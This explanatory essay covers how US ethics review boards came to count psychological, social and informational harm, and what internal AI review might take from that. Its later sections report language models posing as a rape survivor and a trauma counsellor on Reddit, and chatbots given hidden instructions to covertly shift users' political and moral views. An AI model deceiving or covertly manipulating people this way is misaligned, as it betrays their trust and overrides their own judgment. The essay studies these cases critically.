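# How Institutional Review Boards Redefined Harm, and What Internal AI Review Can Learn from It

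## How ethics review of human research works, and what it means by harm

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States, universities and hospitals run many of these boards. Other countries have similar boards, called research ethics committees. US boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share it. The historian Schrag (2009) counts seventeen in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*.

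A review board reads the plan for a study, assesses what might happen to participants, and decides whether the researcher may go ahead. That decision depends heavily on what the board counts as harm. Concern about medical experiments led to the first federal policy in 1966. By 1974, the official definition of harm also included psychological and social injury, and a board today may have to consider whether an interview could cause someone to lose a job.

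### Who sits on a board and what it can do

The current text of the Common Rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no personal or close family tie to the institution. One person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so the rule allows a board made up of four of the institution's own scientists and one outside non-scientist. A member with a stake in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review. Boards can also bring in outside experts, who don't vote.

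A board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. It can send someone to watch the study or the consent process, and it can suspend approval if the researcher breaks the board's conditions or if subjects come to serious harm that nobody expected. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not overrule a refusal, so the board's approval is a requirement and not just advice.

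### Where the boards came from

In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners set out ten principles for research on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarize its demands in the chapter *Regulatory History* as voluntary consent, as little harm as possible, and benefits that outweigh the risks. The Code had less effect than one might expect. In *Report on Charge III*, a government panel's review of research protections in the early 1970s, Katz, Brown and colleagues argued that the cruelty of the camp experiments had hidden the fact that ordinary medical research had always had similar ethical problems on a smaller scale.

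Review committees began at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, which opened its own research hospital in 1953 and required a committee there to approve risky studies in advance. NIH did not require this of the outside researchers it funded, and its grants to them grew from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957, as Schrag recounts. In 1964 New York newspapers reported that a respected cancer researcher with NIH money had injected cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn without telling them what he was doing.

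On February 8, 1966, the Surgeon General, William Stewart, made advance review a condition of research grants from the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency. The policy, restated that July in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966), required a committee of the researcher's "institutional associates" to judge the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of getting their informed consent, and the risks and "potential medical benefits" of the work. A clarification that December confirmed that the policy also covered behavioural and social research. The policy came a few months before Henry Beecher's famous article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, is often given credit for the boards. His article described 22 studies he considered unethical or doubtful, including the Brooklyn injections.

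Early review committees seldom hindered researchers. The sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues interviewed one person at each of 300 institutions with a biomedical review committee. According to the National Academies, they found that 34 percent of the committees had never changed or rejected a project.

In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that Public Health Service doctors in the Tuskegee study had spent forty years observing the course of syphilis in 399 Black men in Alabama. The doctors did not treat the men, even after penicillin became available. According to the National Academies, an ethics committee had apparently reviewed the study, yet it continued until the press reported it.

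The panel that the government appointed to investigate the affair wanted much more than local committees. Katz and colleagues complained that the standards were vague, that outsiders never saw the committees' decisions, and that researchers often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". They proposed a permanent national board, independent of the health department, which would write detailed rules and publish important decisions so that something like case law could build up. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill for a national board but could not find enough support. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which kept the local boards and set up a temporary National Commission to work out the principles they should follow.

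Meanwhile the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had hurried to turn its policy into a regulation, largely to stop Congress from giving the job to a separate agency. The final rule, HEW's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974), barred the department's grantees from any activity involving "human subjects at risk" until a committee had approved it. HEW's *Secretary's Interpretation of “Subject at Risk”* (1976) repeats the rule's definition of a subject at risk as anyone who might suffer injury, "including physical, psychological, or social injury", by taking part in research that departed from the accepted methods of meeting that person's needs.

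Those words brought the wider idea of harm into federal regulation. Schrag traces them to the department's proposal of October 1973, but the proposal's wording was slightly different and, if anything, broader. It covered physical, psychological, sociological "or other" harm, a list that HEW had used in its guidance since 1971. Some of the two hundred comments on the proposal urged the department to limit the rule to physical risks, but the department kept the wider definition.

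The National Commission's best-known product is the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *The Belmont Report* (1979), which rests research ethics on three principles:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who can't. Informed consent follows from it.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. Boards therefore weigh risks against benefits.
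- Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs the choice of subjects. One of the commission's examples is the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor ward patients served as subjects and private patients got most of the improved care.

The commission also changed which studies need review. The 1974 rule required review when a study put its subjects at risk. The commission wanted the rule to cover every "human subject", meaning any person from whom a researcher obtains data by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, whether or not the study could harm them. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, adopted this definition in its rewritten regulation (HHS, 1981). Since then, the likely harm has affected how closely a board examines a study more than whether the rule covers it.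 Other agencies adopted the text in 1991, which made it the Common Rule, and a revised version has applied since January 2019.

### Harm, risk and wrong without harm

The Common Rule defines minimal risk but not harm. A workable definition, common in moral and legal philosophy, is that a harm is a setback to someone's interests. It leaves the person worse off, in some way that matters to them, than they would otherwise have been. For example, a volunteer whose kidneys fail because of a trial drug has been harmed.

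Risk is the possibility of harm, and it depends on both the probability of the harm and its severity. If a blood test gives one volunteer in five a bruise and a drug gives one in 50,000 a stroke, people will call both risks "small", the first because a bruise is minor and the second because a stroke is unlikely. The National Commission noticed this ambiguity and wanted boards to separate probability from severity as clearly as they could, though it admitted that boards would rarely have numbers to work with.

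A researcher can also wrong people without harming them. In the Brooklyn injections, the researcher had satisfied himself that the procedure was perfectly safe, and he thought the word "cancer" would trouble the patients needlessly. Even if he was right about the safety and no patient was worse off afterwards, he had still used 22 people's bodies for his own purposes without asking them.

One could argue that the wrong was also a harm, because people have an interest in controlling what happens to their bodies and he set that interest back. I don't think this is a mistake, exactly, but it makes "harm" cover every breach of anyone's rights, so a board has no way to describe a study that will leave nobody worse off but is still unacceptable. The Common Rule avoids this problem by requiring consent separately from the weighing of risks. A study with no risk can therefore still fail for lack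 of consent, unless the board has grounds to waive it.

The usual list of harms comes from the National Commission: physical, psychological, social, legal and economic. A bad reaction to a drug is a physical harm, and lasting distress after an upsetting experiment is a psychological one. The other three often occur together. If a researcher loses a file that names a man as a heroin user, his friends may drop him (social), the police may charge him (legal) and his employer may fire him (economic). Because the categories are based on what the person loses, they are less useful for finding the cause, which in this case is a single lost file.

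### One study, step by step

Suppose a university psychologist with a federal grant wants to know how nurses cope after giving a patient the wrong drug. She plans to interview 60 nurses about mistakes they have made and keep their names so she can interview them again in a year. The definitions and conditions below come from the eCFR text.

**Is it research?** The rule covers systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which includes her study. If the hospital's managers interviewed the same nurses only to fix their own drug trolleys, the rule probably wouldn't apply, though the nurses would face much the same risk. The rule also excludes journalism and oral history about particular individuals.

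**Does it involve human subjects?** Yes, because the psychologist obtains information about living people by talking to them. The patients may be human subjects too. If the psychologist could readily identify a patient whom a nurse describes, she has obtained identifiable private information about someone who has never heard of her study.

**Is it exempt?** Most of the Common Rule does not apply to eight categories of mostly low-risk research, which are called exempt. Interviews with adults fall into one of these categories if they meet any one of three conditions. The first is that the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. The second is that a leak of the answers could not reasonably expose the person to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. The third is that the board finds the safeguards adequate in a "limited"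 review, which looks only at privacy and confidentiality. The psychologist is keeping names, and a leaked admission of a drug error could end a career, so her study is exempt only if it passes the limited review.

Now suppose she instead brings the nurses into a simulated ward and falsely tells half of them that a drug they gave on a real shift last week has killed someone. The study now needs ordinary review, because it doesn't qualify for the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the rule's examples. Her intervention doesn't meet these conditions, and the deception would disqualify it anyway unless the nurses had agreed beforehand that she might mislead them.

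If a study poses minimal risk and its procedures are on a list that the health secretary publishes, the chair or an experienced member can review it without a meeting, which is called expedited review. The reviewer may approve the study or require changes but may not refuse it. All other studies need the votes of a majority of the members present at a meeting. Most of the board's members must attend, including a non-scientist.

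**Does it meet the criteria for approval?** Section 46.111 of the regulation sets these out, and a study must satisfy all that apply to it:

1. The design exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk.
2. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of subjects is equitable.
4. The researcher will seek informed consent, to the extent that the rule requires it.
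5. The researcher will document that consent, unless the board has properly waived documentation.
6. Where appropriate, the researcher will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.
7. Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and keeps the data confidential.

Subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, must have additional safeguards.

The false report of a death may fail one of the first criteria in this list. If the researcher could learn the same thing from a false report of a minor error, the fatal version adds needless risk. Because the nurses gain nothing from the study, only the knowledge it produces can justify it. The board weighs that knowledge against the risks of the study itself, leaving aside the long-range effects of applying the findings. If she recruits only trainees, through the supervisor who grades them, the selection looks unfair and the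 consent doubtful.

The design also involves deception. The National Commission considered withholding information justified only if the study truly needed it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for telling subjects the truth afterwards, where appropriate. A board would very likely send this design back.

These review paths may soon change. According to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for some low-risk research and simplify the process for making trivial changes to a study's plan.

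### Minimal risk, and whose daily life

The definition of minimal risk affects several steps in that sequence. In the eCFR text, a study carries minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort expected from it are no greater "in and of themselves" than what people ordinarily encounter "in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. Probability and magnitude both count, so a one-in-a-million chance of death and a near-certain moment of boredom can each be minimal risk, but a near-certain moment of severe pain is not.

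The definition doesn't specify whose daily life counts, and people's lives differ enormously. One could compare the study's risks with those its own subjects already face. A child on a street with regular shootings lives with more danger than a child in a quiet suburb, so on this reading a researcher could expose the first child to more danger and still call the risk minimal. That seems perverse, because it makes people's existing misfortune a reason to protect them less. The National Commission had argued nearly the opposite, that when research carries risk and offers no treatment, researchers should usually turn first to people with fewer burdens.

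The alternative is to compare the study's risks with those of an ordinary healthy person's life. The separate 1978 rules for research on prisoners do this explicitly. This sets the same limit on minimal risk for everyone, which seems to me the better reading of the general rule too, though it can give odd results. A leukaemia patient may have needles in the hip so often that one more makes little difference to her, but it would count as more than minimal risk because healthy people hardly ever have one. Someone also has to decide which ordinary risks, such as driving on motorways or playing rugby, belong in the comparison.

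Two boards can treat the nurse study differently because the definition doesn't settle whether to judge risk against the nurses' own lives or those of people in general. A board that used the nurses' lives could argue that a short false alarm adds little to the fear of a fatal error that is already part of their work. A board that used the lives of people in general would put the study well above the threshold, since most people are never told that they have killed someone.

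### Review inside an AI company

Pre-deployment review is an AI company's assessment of a model or feature before release, and it can end in approval, changes, delay or a decision not to release. Like IRB review, it happens in advance, but the Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, does not cover most product releases. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and a company that pays for its own product usually has no such tie. Tests of whether a product is ready for release are also not normally research under the rule, because they are not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Novelty doesn't change that, since the National Commission held that a medical procedure does not become research merely by being new. Staff who probe a model for dangerous answers are collecting information about the model, which is not a living individual.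 The people who will later use the product, or whom a user might injure with its help, are not research subjects either. A company that studied its users in order to publish findings about chatbots and loneliness, for example, could well be doing research on human subjects as the rule defines them, but without the federal tie the rule would still not require it to seek a board's approval. A university team that ran the same study on a federal grant would have to get that approval or show that the study was exempt.

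## Psychological harm

Loneliness, the subject of that imagined study, is one of many things that review boards call psychological harm. The term covers at least four conditions, and researchers need different methods to detect them:

- Passing discomfort is boredom, embarrassment or sadness that fades within hours or days. People can report it if someone asks them at the time.
- Lasting distress is fear, low mood or bad memories that go on for weeks or longer. A researcher who questions people only as they leave the laboratory will miss it.
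- Damage to self-regard is shame, or a lower opinion of oneself, because of something one did or learned in the study. A person can sleep soundly and do their job and still suffer from it.
- Unnoticed manipulation is a change in someone's feelings or opinions that they don't know anybody has caused. They can't report it, so the researcher has to compare them with similar people whom nobody tried to influence.

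Passing discomfort will often count as minimal risk because it is common in daily life. Manipulation is harder to classify because it can wrong someone without harming him. If someone uses a hidden prompt to get a smoker to quit, they have wronged him by influencing him without his knowledge, but he is better off. Using a hidden prompt to get him to start again would also harm him.

### Milgram's subjects

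The experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are the standard case, and psychologists still disagree about how much harm they did. Each volunteer believed he was helping with a study of punishment and memory. A rigged draw made him the "teacher", while the "learner", an actor, sat strapped to a chair in another room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher didn't know that. If he hesitated, the experimenter urged him on, and eventually told him that he had no other choice. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one version of the experiment, in which 26 of 40 subjects went all the way to the last switch.

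Milgram wrote that his subjects sweated, trembled, stuttered and groaned, and that such reactions were typical. The psychologist Diana Baumrind was appalled. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), she argued that the loss of dignity, self-esteem and trust in "rational authority" was probably more harmful in the long run than this distress. She also thought Milgram's results didn't justify the harm. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she argued that medical researchers may sometimes have to harm volunteers because they can't get their results any other way, but social psychologists are unlikely to save any lives.

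Milgram replied that he had not expected such extreme tension. That was false, at least for the main experiments. In a research proposal from January 1961, months before those experiments began, he predicted "extreme tension" in some subjects (quoted in Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*).

Milgram also argued that he had respected his subjects' dignity, because each of them was free to obey or refuse. Fourteen of the 40 did refuse. But Kelman (1972), in *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, observed that people in a study tend to feel they have neither the knowledge nor the right to question the researcher, and he cited Milgram's findings as evidence. Those findings weaken Milgram's defence, because they showed how poorly people resist authority.

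Milgram's follow-up survey was a better argument. According to the Open University's *The case for the defence*, 84 percent of those who answered were glad to have taken part and 1.3 percent were very sorry. It also reports that a psychiatrist who examined former subjects found no lasting harm. A later team read the comments of 659 of the roughly 800 volunteers, and Macquarie University's *Psychologists say Milgram's famous experiment on obedience to authority has been misunderstood* reports that most of them were very happy to have participated.

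These figures make it unlikely that most subjects suffered badly, but they are much weaker evidence about the few who might have. As The Psychologist points out, people filled in the survey well after they had learned what the experiment was for, and the explanation influenced their answers. The psychiatrist also saw very few of them. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) reports that Milgram's team invited 120 of the 780 subjects to an interview and only 32 came. The other 88 may have been content, or they may have been too distressed to return.

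Some of the worst distress came after the experiment. The journalist Gina Perry spent four years on the Yale archives and found that about 600 of Milgram's subjects left the laboratory believing the shocks were real. This contradicts the usual story, repeated by the Open University, that he told them the truth at once. Milgram feared that word would get around New Haven and spoil later sessions. According to Russell, the experimenter typically told subjects that the labels on the machine were meant for mice and small rats, so the learner had not been in as much pain as he seemed. This didn't reassure everyone. One man checked the death notices in the local paper, and another reported a night of cold sweat and nightmares because he thought he might have killed the learner. Milgram mailed a fuller explanation about a year later.

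Baumrind couldn't have known any of this in 1964. Perry also found subjects who were still troubled fifty years later, though Brannigan concedes that Perry's evidence is anecdotal, since she could trace only some of them and had access to only 140 recordings. A decade before Perry's book, the National Academies had written that they knew of no documented lasting harm from the experiments. That claim is hard to maintain now, but nobody can say what share of the subjects suffered lasting harm.

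Whether Milgram's subjects were glad afterward is relevant to whether he harmed them, but Baumrind also objected to how he treated them. Even if every subject had gone home happy, Milgram would still have lied to them and told them they couldn't stop.

### How behavioural research came under review

Schrag finds little support for the idea that this quarrel led the government to regulate psychological experiments. His history gives more weight to the opinion of James Shannon, the director of NIH, who thought the real trouble came from "the behavioral scientist who probes into the sex life of an insecure person", not from the scientist with a needle. Congress was uneasy too. In June 1965 Congressman Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on invasions of privacy, including the personality tests that federal agencies gave to employees and job applicants.

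Others thought Shannon was wrong. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind the 1966 policy, later said that he and his co-writers had certainly not meant to cover surveys and questionnaires, because these don't do the kinds of harm that medical studies can. The social scientists NIH consulted in June 1966 accepted that research could cause psychological harm, but many doubted that a local committee was the right way to prevent it. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported their fear that some committees would be overzealous and others would become rubber stamps. The anthropologist Margaret Mead rejected the whole idea because, she said, anthropologists have informants, not subjects.

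The Public Health Service went ahead anyway, and on December 12, 1966, it issued the clarification that brought behavioural and social research under the policy. For studies without personal risk, the text quoted by the National Academies lists voluntary participation, confidentiality and the misuse of findings as concerns, but not distress. It also says that some studies might not need the subject's full consent or even his "knowledgeable participation", which is hard to reconcile with voluntary participation if he doesn't know about the study. The department's 1971 guide went further and warned of discomfort, harassment and "demeaning or dehumanizing conditions".

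Officials made psychological harm a ground for review without much evidence that it occurred. Schrag writes that NIH was still arguing in 1979 that some surveys could cause psychological distress, without naming one that had. The best figures came from a survey that the National Commission ordered in 1976, in which four of 729 behavioural projects reported "harmful effects".

The low figure is a count of projects, not people, so it can't give the risk to any one subject. It also includes only harm that someone noticed and reported. If a subject went home ashamed and told nobody, the project would still have looked harmless. And because the surveyed institutions already had review committees, the low figure could mean either that behavioural research was safe or that the committees had already stopped the dangerous studies.

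### Asking about trauma

Later researchers have done much better with the narrower question of whether answering questions about painful subjects hurts people. Boards often suspect that it does. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined results from 70 samples totaling 73,959 adults who had taken part in trauma research. Some felt immediate distress, which was greater among people with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder, particularly in interviews. But the distress was not extreme, and people generally found the experience positive and didn't regret it.

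To measure how much of the distress comes from the questions, researchers need a comparison with people who answer blander ones. In *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues describe two such experiments in Australia and New Zealand. In one, 337 people answered both neutral questions and questions about anxiety and depression, and rated their distress after each. In the other, they randomly assigned 871 people to answer either questions about trauma symptoms or a control survey.

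Most earlier experiments had tested only whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Paing and colleagues therefore decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations would be too small to matter. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) In both experiments, they ruled out any larger effect. The questions about anxiety and depression raised distress by only 0.10 standard deviations.

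A few people can react severely even when the average barely changes, though. If a questionnaire has no effect on 99 people and raises the distress of one other by three standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, far inside the limits that Paing and colleagues set. The people most at risk do seem to react more. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, a study of about 380 young people in child protection services, those with severe trauma symptoms found the questionnaire more distressing. Even so, on a scale from 0 to 6, the whole group's average rating was 2.2 for distress and 4.6 for whether they would still have agreed to take part had they known what it would be like.

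The evidence also lacks data on people who drop out. Paing and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't finish the survey, and these people may have been the most upset. That hardly matters here, because only six people in each experiment failed to finish. More people may be lost earlier, when they read what a study is about and decide not to sign up. *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, a study of university students in Northern Ireland, reports no difference in perceived drawbacks between those who had unwanted sexual experiences and those who had not. But its advertisements had told everyone the subject in advance, so its results are good evidence about people who choose to answer such questions, but weak evidence about what would happen if a researcher put them to a whole class without warning.

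### Asking about suicide

The fear is greatest for questions about suicide, where the worst outcome is death. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65 percent of responding ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), Madelyn Gould and her colleagues tested whether asking students about suicide causes distress or suicidal thoughts. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm that a treatment or test causes by accident.) They surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State and randomly chose which classes would get questions about suicide. Two days later they surveyed both groups again, and 4.7 percent of the students who had already answered the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9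 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distress was also about the same in both groups. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who got the questions reported fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who did not.

Researchers have pooled studies of this kind several times:

| Review | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* | 18 | Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29 percent lower |
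| DeCou and Schumann, in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) | 13 | No significant harm |
| *What's the harm in asking?*, from the CHEO Research Institute in Canada | 17 reviewed, 8 pooled | No significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress |

The apparent benefit in the first row deserves some caution. Blades and colleagues report a fall in suicidal thoughts from before the questions to after them, but people who are in a bad state when a study starts often improve on their own. The evidence that the questions do no harm is stronger, because the Canadian team compared people who got the questions with people who didn't. The team still wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

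None of these studies can rule out rare but catastrophic harm. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the New York trial could have missed a real increase of about two percentage points in suicidal thoughts, or twenty students in a school of a thousand. The uncertainty is worse for suicide attempts. If 1,172 students answer a question and none of them later attempts suicide, we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about one in 390. That would not rule out a risk of one in 400, which no school would accept, and ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 would take a far larger trial.

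Boards should compare the likely risks of approving a study with those of refusing it, and require a plan for anyone who says they are in danger. One commentator has concluded that committees should judge each study with the possibility of a single suicide attempt in mind, but nobody can exclude that possibility for any activity, including a decision not to ask about suicide. If asking leads even a few teenagers to get help, refusing the study could also lead to a death, and the board would never hear about it.

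### Experiments on people who did not know

Milgram's subjects at least knew they were in an experiment. The people in two well-known online studies did not.

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that the software hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

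When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.02 standard deviations. The average user wrote about 200 words during the week of the study, so this amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people.

If the effect was spread evenly, it is very hard to call it a harm, since no single person would have been noticeably worse off. But the effect may not have been even. About 155,000 people saw the gloomier feed, and anyone who used Facebook in English could have been among them, whatever their state of mind. If one in 10,000 was already close to a crisis and the feed made things worse, about 15 people suffered real harm. The study had no way to find them because it counted words, not symptoms.

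The wrong is easier to see than the harm. The paper states that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy, but accepting general terms does not mean agreeing to let researchers try to alter one's mood. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, decided that its own review did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, agreed that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that people may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

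Facebook's defenders could fairly point out that the company adjusts the feed all the time, and that a user is no better off if a commercial test, rather than an experiment, makes their feed gloomier. This is a good reason to think the study added little harm, but a much weaker excuse for the lack of consent. It could equally be a reason to hold the commercial tests to a higher standard.

In the second case, between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first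 guessed the age, sex, politics and other traits of the person receiving the reply from their earlier posts. The moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the bots' tactics, cites a report that the study's leader received a warning and that the university's ethics committee planned a stricter review process.

The researchers' draft paper reported that the bots changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human commenters. Changing their minds was hardly a harm in itself, since people had come to the forum to hear arguments against their views. The moderators said the university told them that the study's risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The university may have been right, but nobody measured the users' distress before or after the study.

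The most likely psychological harm came from learning about the deception. Someone who had written frankly about abuse to an apparent fellow survivor now learned that the survivor was software. Staying silent would have avoided that harm, whereas in Milgram's case silence kept people frightened. Researchers owe subjects the truth whether it reduces their distress or increases it, so avoiding harm can't be the only test of whether to tell them.

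The wrong in Zurich was also worse than in Facebook's experiment. Facebook filtered real posts by users' friends, while the Zurich researchers used accounts of invented people with painful histories to win the trust of strangers. The university said its ethics committee had warned that the project was exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding.

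### What is known about chatbots

Far more people now talk to AI knowingly. In an October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some companies now test for such attachment before a release. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate for suicidal planning or intent amounts to roughly 1.2 million people a week.

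An enormous number of people are in danger, which is a good reason to care how the chatbot replies to them, but it doesn't show that the chatbot put them in danger. A prevalence rate is the share of a group that has some condition, while a causal effect is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened to them without the supposed cause.

If 1,500 of a million users show suicidal intent in some week, the published rate is 0.15 percent whether the chatbot harmed or helped users overall. Perhaps 1,000 of them would have been suicidal anyway and the chatbot drove another 500 to it. Or perhaps 2,000 users would have been suicidal and the chatbot talked 500 of them out of it. Small rates are also sensitive to detection errors. A detector that wrongly flags one untroubled user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1 percent by itself.

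A randomized trial can separate these possibilities if it randomizes the suspected cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot each day, and those who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

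The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a few minutes a day, so the trial doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random and include some people who use no chatbot.

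The evidence on manipulation is better because researchers have randomized the manipulation itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which participants used a chatbot for ordinary purposes. After an initial period, some got a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved people by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden campaign would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile, and the open argument would take them to about the 64th.

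The researchers chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it, so the small effect is reassuring about this kind of manipulation. The tenfold gap may be exaggerated, though, because they measured the open conversation's effect in the same survey that contained the conversation, and part of that effect could fade.

A chatbot can also hide its purpose while discussing the subject openly, and this may be more effective. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that presented itself as a neutral ethics coach and spent about five minutes discussing an immoral act with people who had already rated the act from 1 to 9. It had hidden instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. The researchers found that the changes lasted.

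People in that experiment may have felt no discomfort, so a questionnaire about distress would not have detected a problem. It is harder to say whether the change harmed them. The chatbot had instructions to make their judgments more reflective, and some people may well have ended up with better ones. But it chose which way to push each person based only on their first rating, not on what was true about the act, so if that rating was already right, the chatbot could only push them away from it.

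## Privacy and the harm done by information

The people who discussed immoral acts with that chatbot also left a record of what they thought about them. If an employer or a spouse read it, the record could do damage that has nothing to do with persuasion. People usually call this a loss of privacy, but that phrase mixes up several things, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. Suppose a sociologist is studying how much families drink:

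- Privacy is a person's control over access to himself. If the sociologist goes through a family's bins before dawn to count the bottles, she has invaded their privacy.
- Confidentiality concerns what happens to information after someone has given it. If the father keeps a drinking diary for her and she leaves it on a train, she has broken confidentiality, although she never intruded on him.
- Informational harm is damage done by what becomes known or inferred about a person. If the father's employer reads the diary and fires him, he has suffered it.

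Each of these can happen without the others. If a stranger finds the diary and throws it away, the breach harms nobody. The employer might also guess at the drinking from the father's sick days in the company's own files and fire him, although nobody has pried or betrayed a confidence. A locked filing cabinet would keep the diary safe, but it wouldn't help with the bins or the employer's guess.

The bins are the hardest case to explain. If the sociologist records the number of bottles without a name and tells nobody, the family is no worse off and will never know. She has still wronged them, because it was up to them whether a stranger could study their drinking. An intrusion can be wrong even if nothing leaks. If she had climbed through the kitchen window to count the bottles, keeping the number to herself would be no defence. One could fairly reply that the family gave up control when they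 put the bottles out on the street, but that argument is only about whether a bin is private.

Some government lawyers held much the same view in the 1960s. Stark, a sociologist who worked in the archives, argues that the federal rules were always meant both to prevent harm and to protect a right not to be researched, even when everyone involved thought the research harmless. One NIH lawyer told the surgeon general that only the individual, "with all his ignorance, superstitions and foibles", could decide whether to take part, and that he needed no reason. This is a good argument for asking people's permission but a weaker one for a committee, since someone who has freely agreed to an interview has already exercised the right.

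### How privacy entered review

Congressman Gallagher's hearings in June 1965 are best known for the personality tests, but Schrag notes that they also covered electronic eavesdropping, the farm census questionnaire, peepholes in government buildings and snooping in people's trash. Research came up almost by accident, when Gallagher's subcommittee asked about all the questionnaires the federal government used and an official mentioned mental health studies funded by the Public Health Service. The official assured the members that participation was voluntary, so no question of invading privacy arose.

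Gallagher and his allies still asked the Service to make privacy "a matter of paramount concern" whenever it sponsored such tests or questionnaires. The Service replied that it endorsed voluntary participation as a guideline, which committed it to very little. The official had treated privacy as only a matter of consent, but people can willingly answer questions about their sex lives and still suffer badly if the answers get out. They can also suffer from how a tester interprets their answers. According to Stark, critics saw the personality tests as an indirect means of discrimination, because the scores closely tracked whether someone had a traditional white middle-class upbringing.

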